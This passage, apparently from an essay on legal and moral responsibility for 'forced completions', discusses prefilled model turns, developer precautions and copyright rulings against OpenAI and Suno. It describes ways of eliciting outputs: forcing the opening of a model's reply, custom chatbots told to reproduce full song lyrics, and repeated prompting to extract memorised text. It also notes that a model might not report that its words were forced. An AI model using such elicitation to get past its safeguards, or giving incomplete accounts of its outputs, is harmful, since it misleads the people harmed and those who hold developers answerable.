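The developer's best defense is that it cannot prevent every harmful forced completion. No known training method makes a model recover from every forced opening, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Making developers pay for all harm that follows forced text would also give them a reason to keep weights private and shut out independent testers. These are good arguments against unlimited liability, but they only weakly defend a developer that omits a cheap and effective precaution.

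**The model** is a candidate for responsibility because the continuation can reflect its standing tendencies. Another model might have added that it knew of no such conviction. Reflecting those tendencies may be enough for attributability in a thin sense, even if the model has no values that its conduct could express.

Accountability requires more. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's description of responsibility as a relation in which someone is responsible to others for something. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* argues that people who hold someone answerable must be ready to listen to the answer, and must consider that person's capacities both at the time of the conduct and when they ask for an answer. The baker would learn little from asking the model, which might not even report that someone had forced its words.

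A model has no money to compensate someone harmed by a forced completion. Its developer can retrain it, but that is a repair and makes sense whether or not the model deserves blame. Someone who attributes desires to models might hold a future system accountable if it remembered its conduct, understood a complaint and could make amends. Its developer and deployer would still be responsible for their own choices.

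In the bakery case, the man should be responsible for nearly all of the loss, and the app's operator for some of it if the app hid which words were his and which were the model's. The developer's share grows as more of the harm comes from what the model added and as an effective precaution becomes easier to take.

### How courts have treated prompted outputs

Some recent copyright cases raise a similar problem, because the people complaining about an output had worked to obtain it. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court I ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, a German music rights organization. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT about nine German songs, with questions as simple as what a song's lyrics were. They put some of the questions to custom versions of the chatbot, which they had told to act as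 an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full, and in which they had switched off web search.

OpenAI argued that the users were responsible because the lyrics could not appear without their input (Euronews, 2025). The court disagreed because OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and the questions had not dictated the content of the answers. For the copying in the outputs, the court relied on *Tatherrschaft* (control over the act), an idea from German criminal law. It accepted that control might pass to a user who provokes an output, but found that triggering a copy with a simple prompt was not enough. The court also refused to compare ChatGPT to an internet radio recorder, whose user counts as the person making the copy.

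If a user forced the first verse of a song and let the model write the second, it would be harder to argue that the user had left the content open. The ruling does not define how much a user must do to provoke an output. The court also found that storing the lyrics in the model was itself copying, and that OpenAI made them available to the public by letting people retrieve them. A user's control over a particular output would matter less to those findings. But the court relied on simple prompts for those findings too, so lyrics that appeared only after a long forced passage would be a harder case, like the memorized books that emerge only when a tester supplies the preceding text.

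The court did not treat the model as something that could be responsible. When it considered whether the lyrics might be lawful quotations, it said that quotation requires intellectual engagement with the work, which models are not capable of, and that nobody can assess a model's intention.

The ruling was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The article also reports that the same court ruled against Suno, whose system generates music, on July 31, 2026. The law firm CMS says Suno argued that the outputs came mainly from GEMA's prompts. A post on the blog p4sc4l reports that GEMA supplied each song's title, original lyrics and musical style, but not its melody, harmony or rhythm. It documented 176 prompts for one song and four for another.

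This is closer to a forced completion, because the claimant provided part of the protected work and the system provided the rest. The court still held the provider, not the user, liable (Reed Smith, 2026), though this judgment is not final either. The Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) also bars Suno from reproducing altered versions of the songs without GEMA's consent. The number of prompts helps indicate how often an ordinary user would get such a result, but it doesn't explain where the melody came from.

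*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in the United States in December 2023, and OpenAI responded with a stronger version of the argument about provocation. OpenAI alleged in a February 2024 motion that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, had needed tens of thousands of attempts, and had fed the model parts of the articles it wanted it to reproduce. The newspaper's lawyer replied that the newspaper had only used the products to look for evidence of copying. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. At that stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so he did not have to decide whether the newspaper's prompts made it responsible for the outputs.

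The Court of Justice of the European Union may soon say more about the user's role. In a dispute between the Hungarian publisher Like Company and Google, a Hungarian court asked it whether a chatbot's provider reproduces an article when the user's instruction matches or refers to the article's text. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court in November that this question was admissible. According to Digital Policy Alert, he also found that chatbots that retrieve and reuse press articles may infringe publishers' rights. The case concerns articles from the web, not text that a model has memorized, and the advice does not bind the court.

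Neither the GEMA case against OpenAI nor the *New York Times* case depends on words that someone forced into the model's turn. To apply the Munich court's idea of control to such words, a judge would need to know how much of the protected text the user had typed, which the finished reply might not show.
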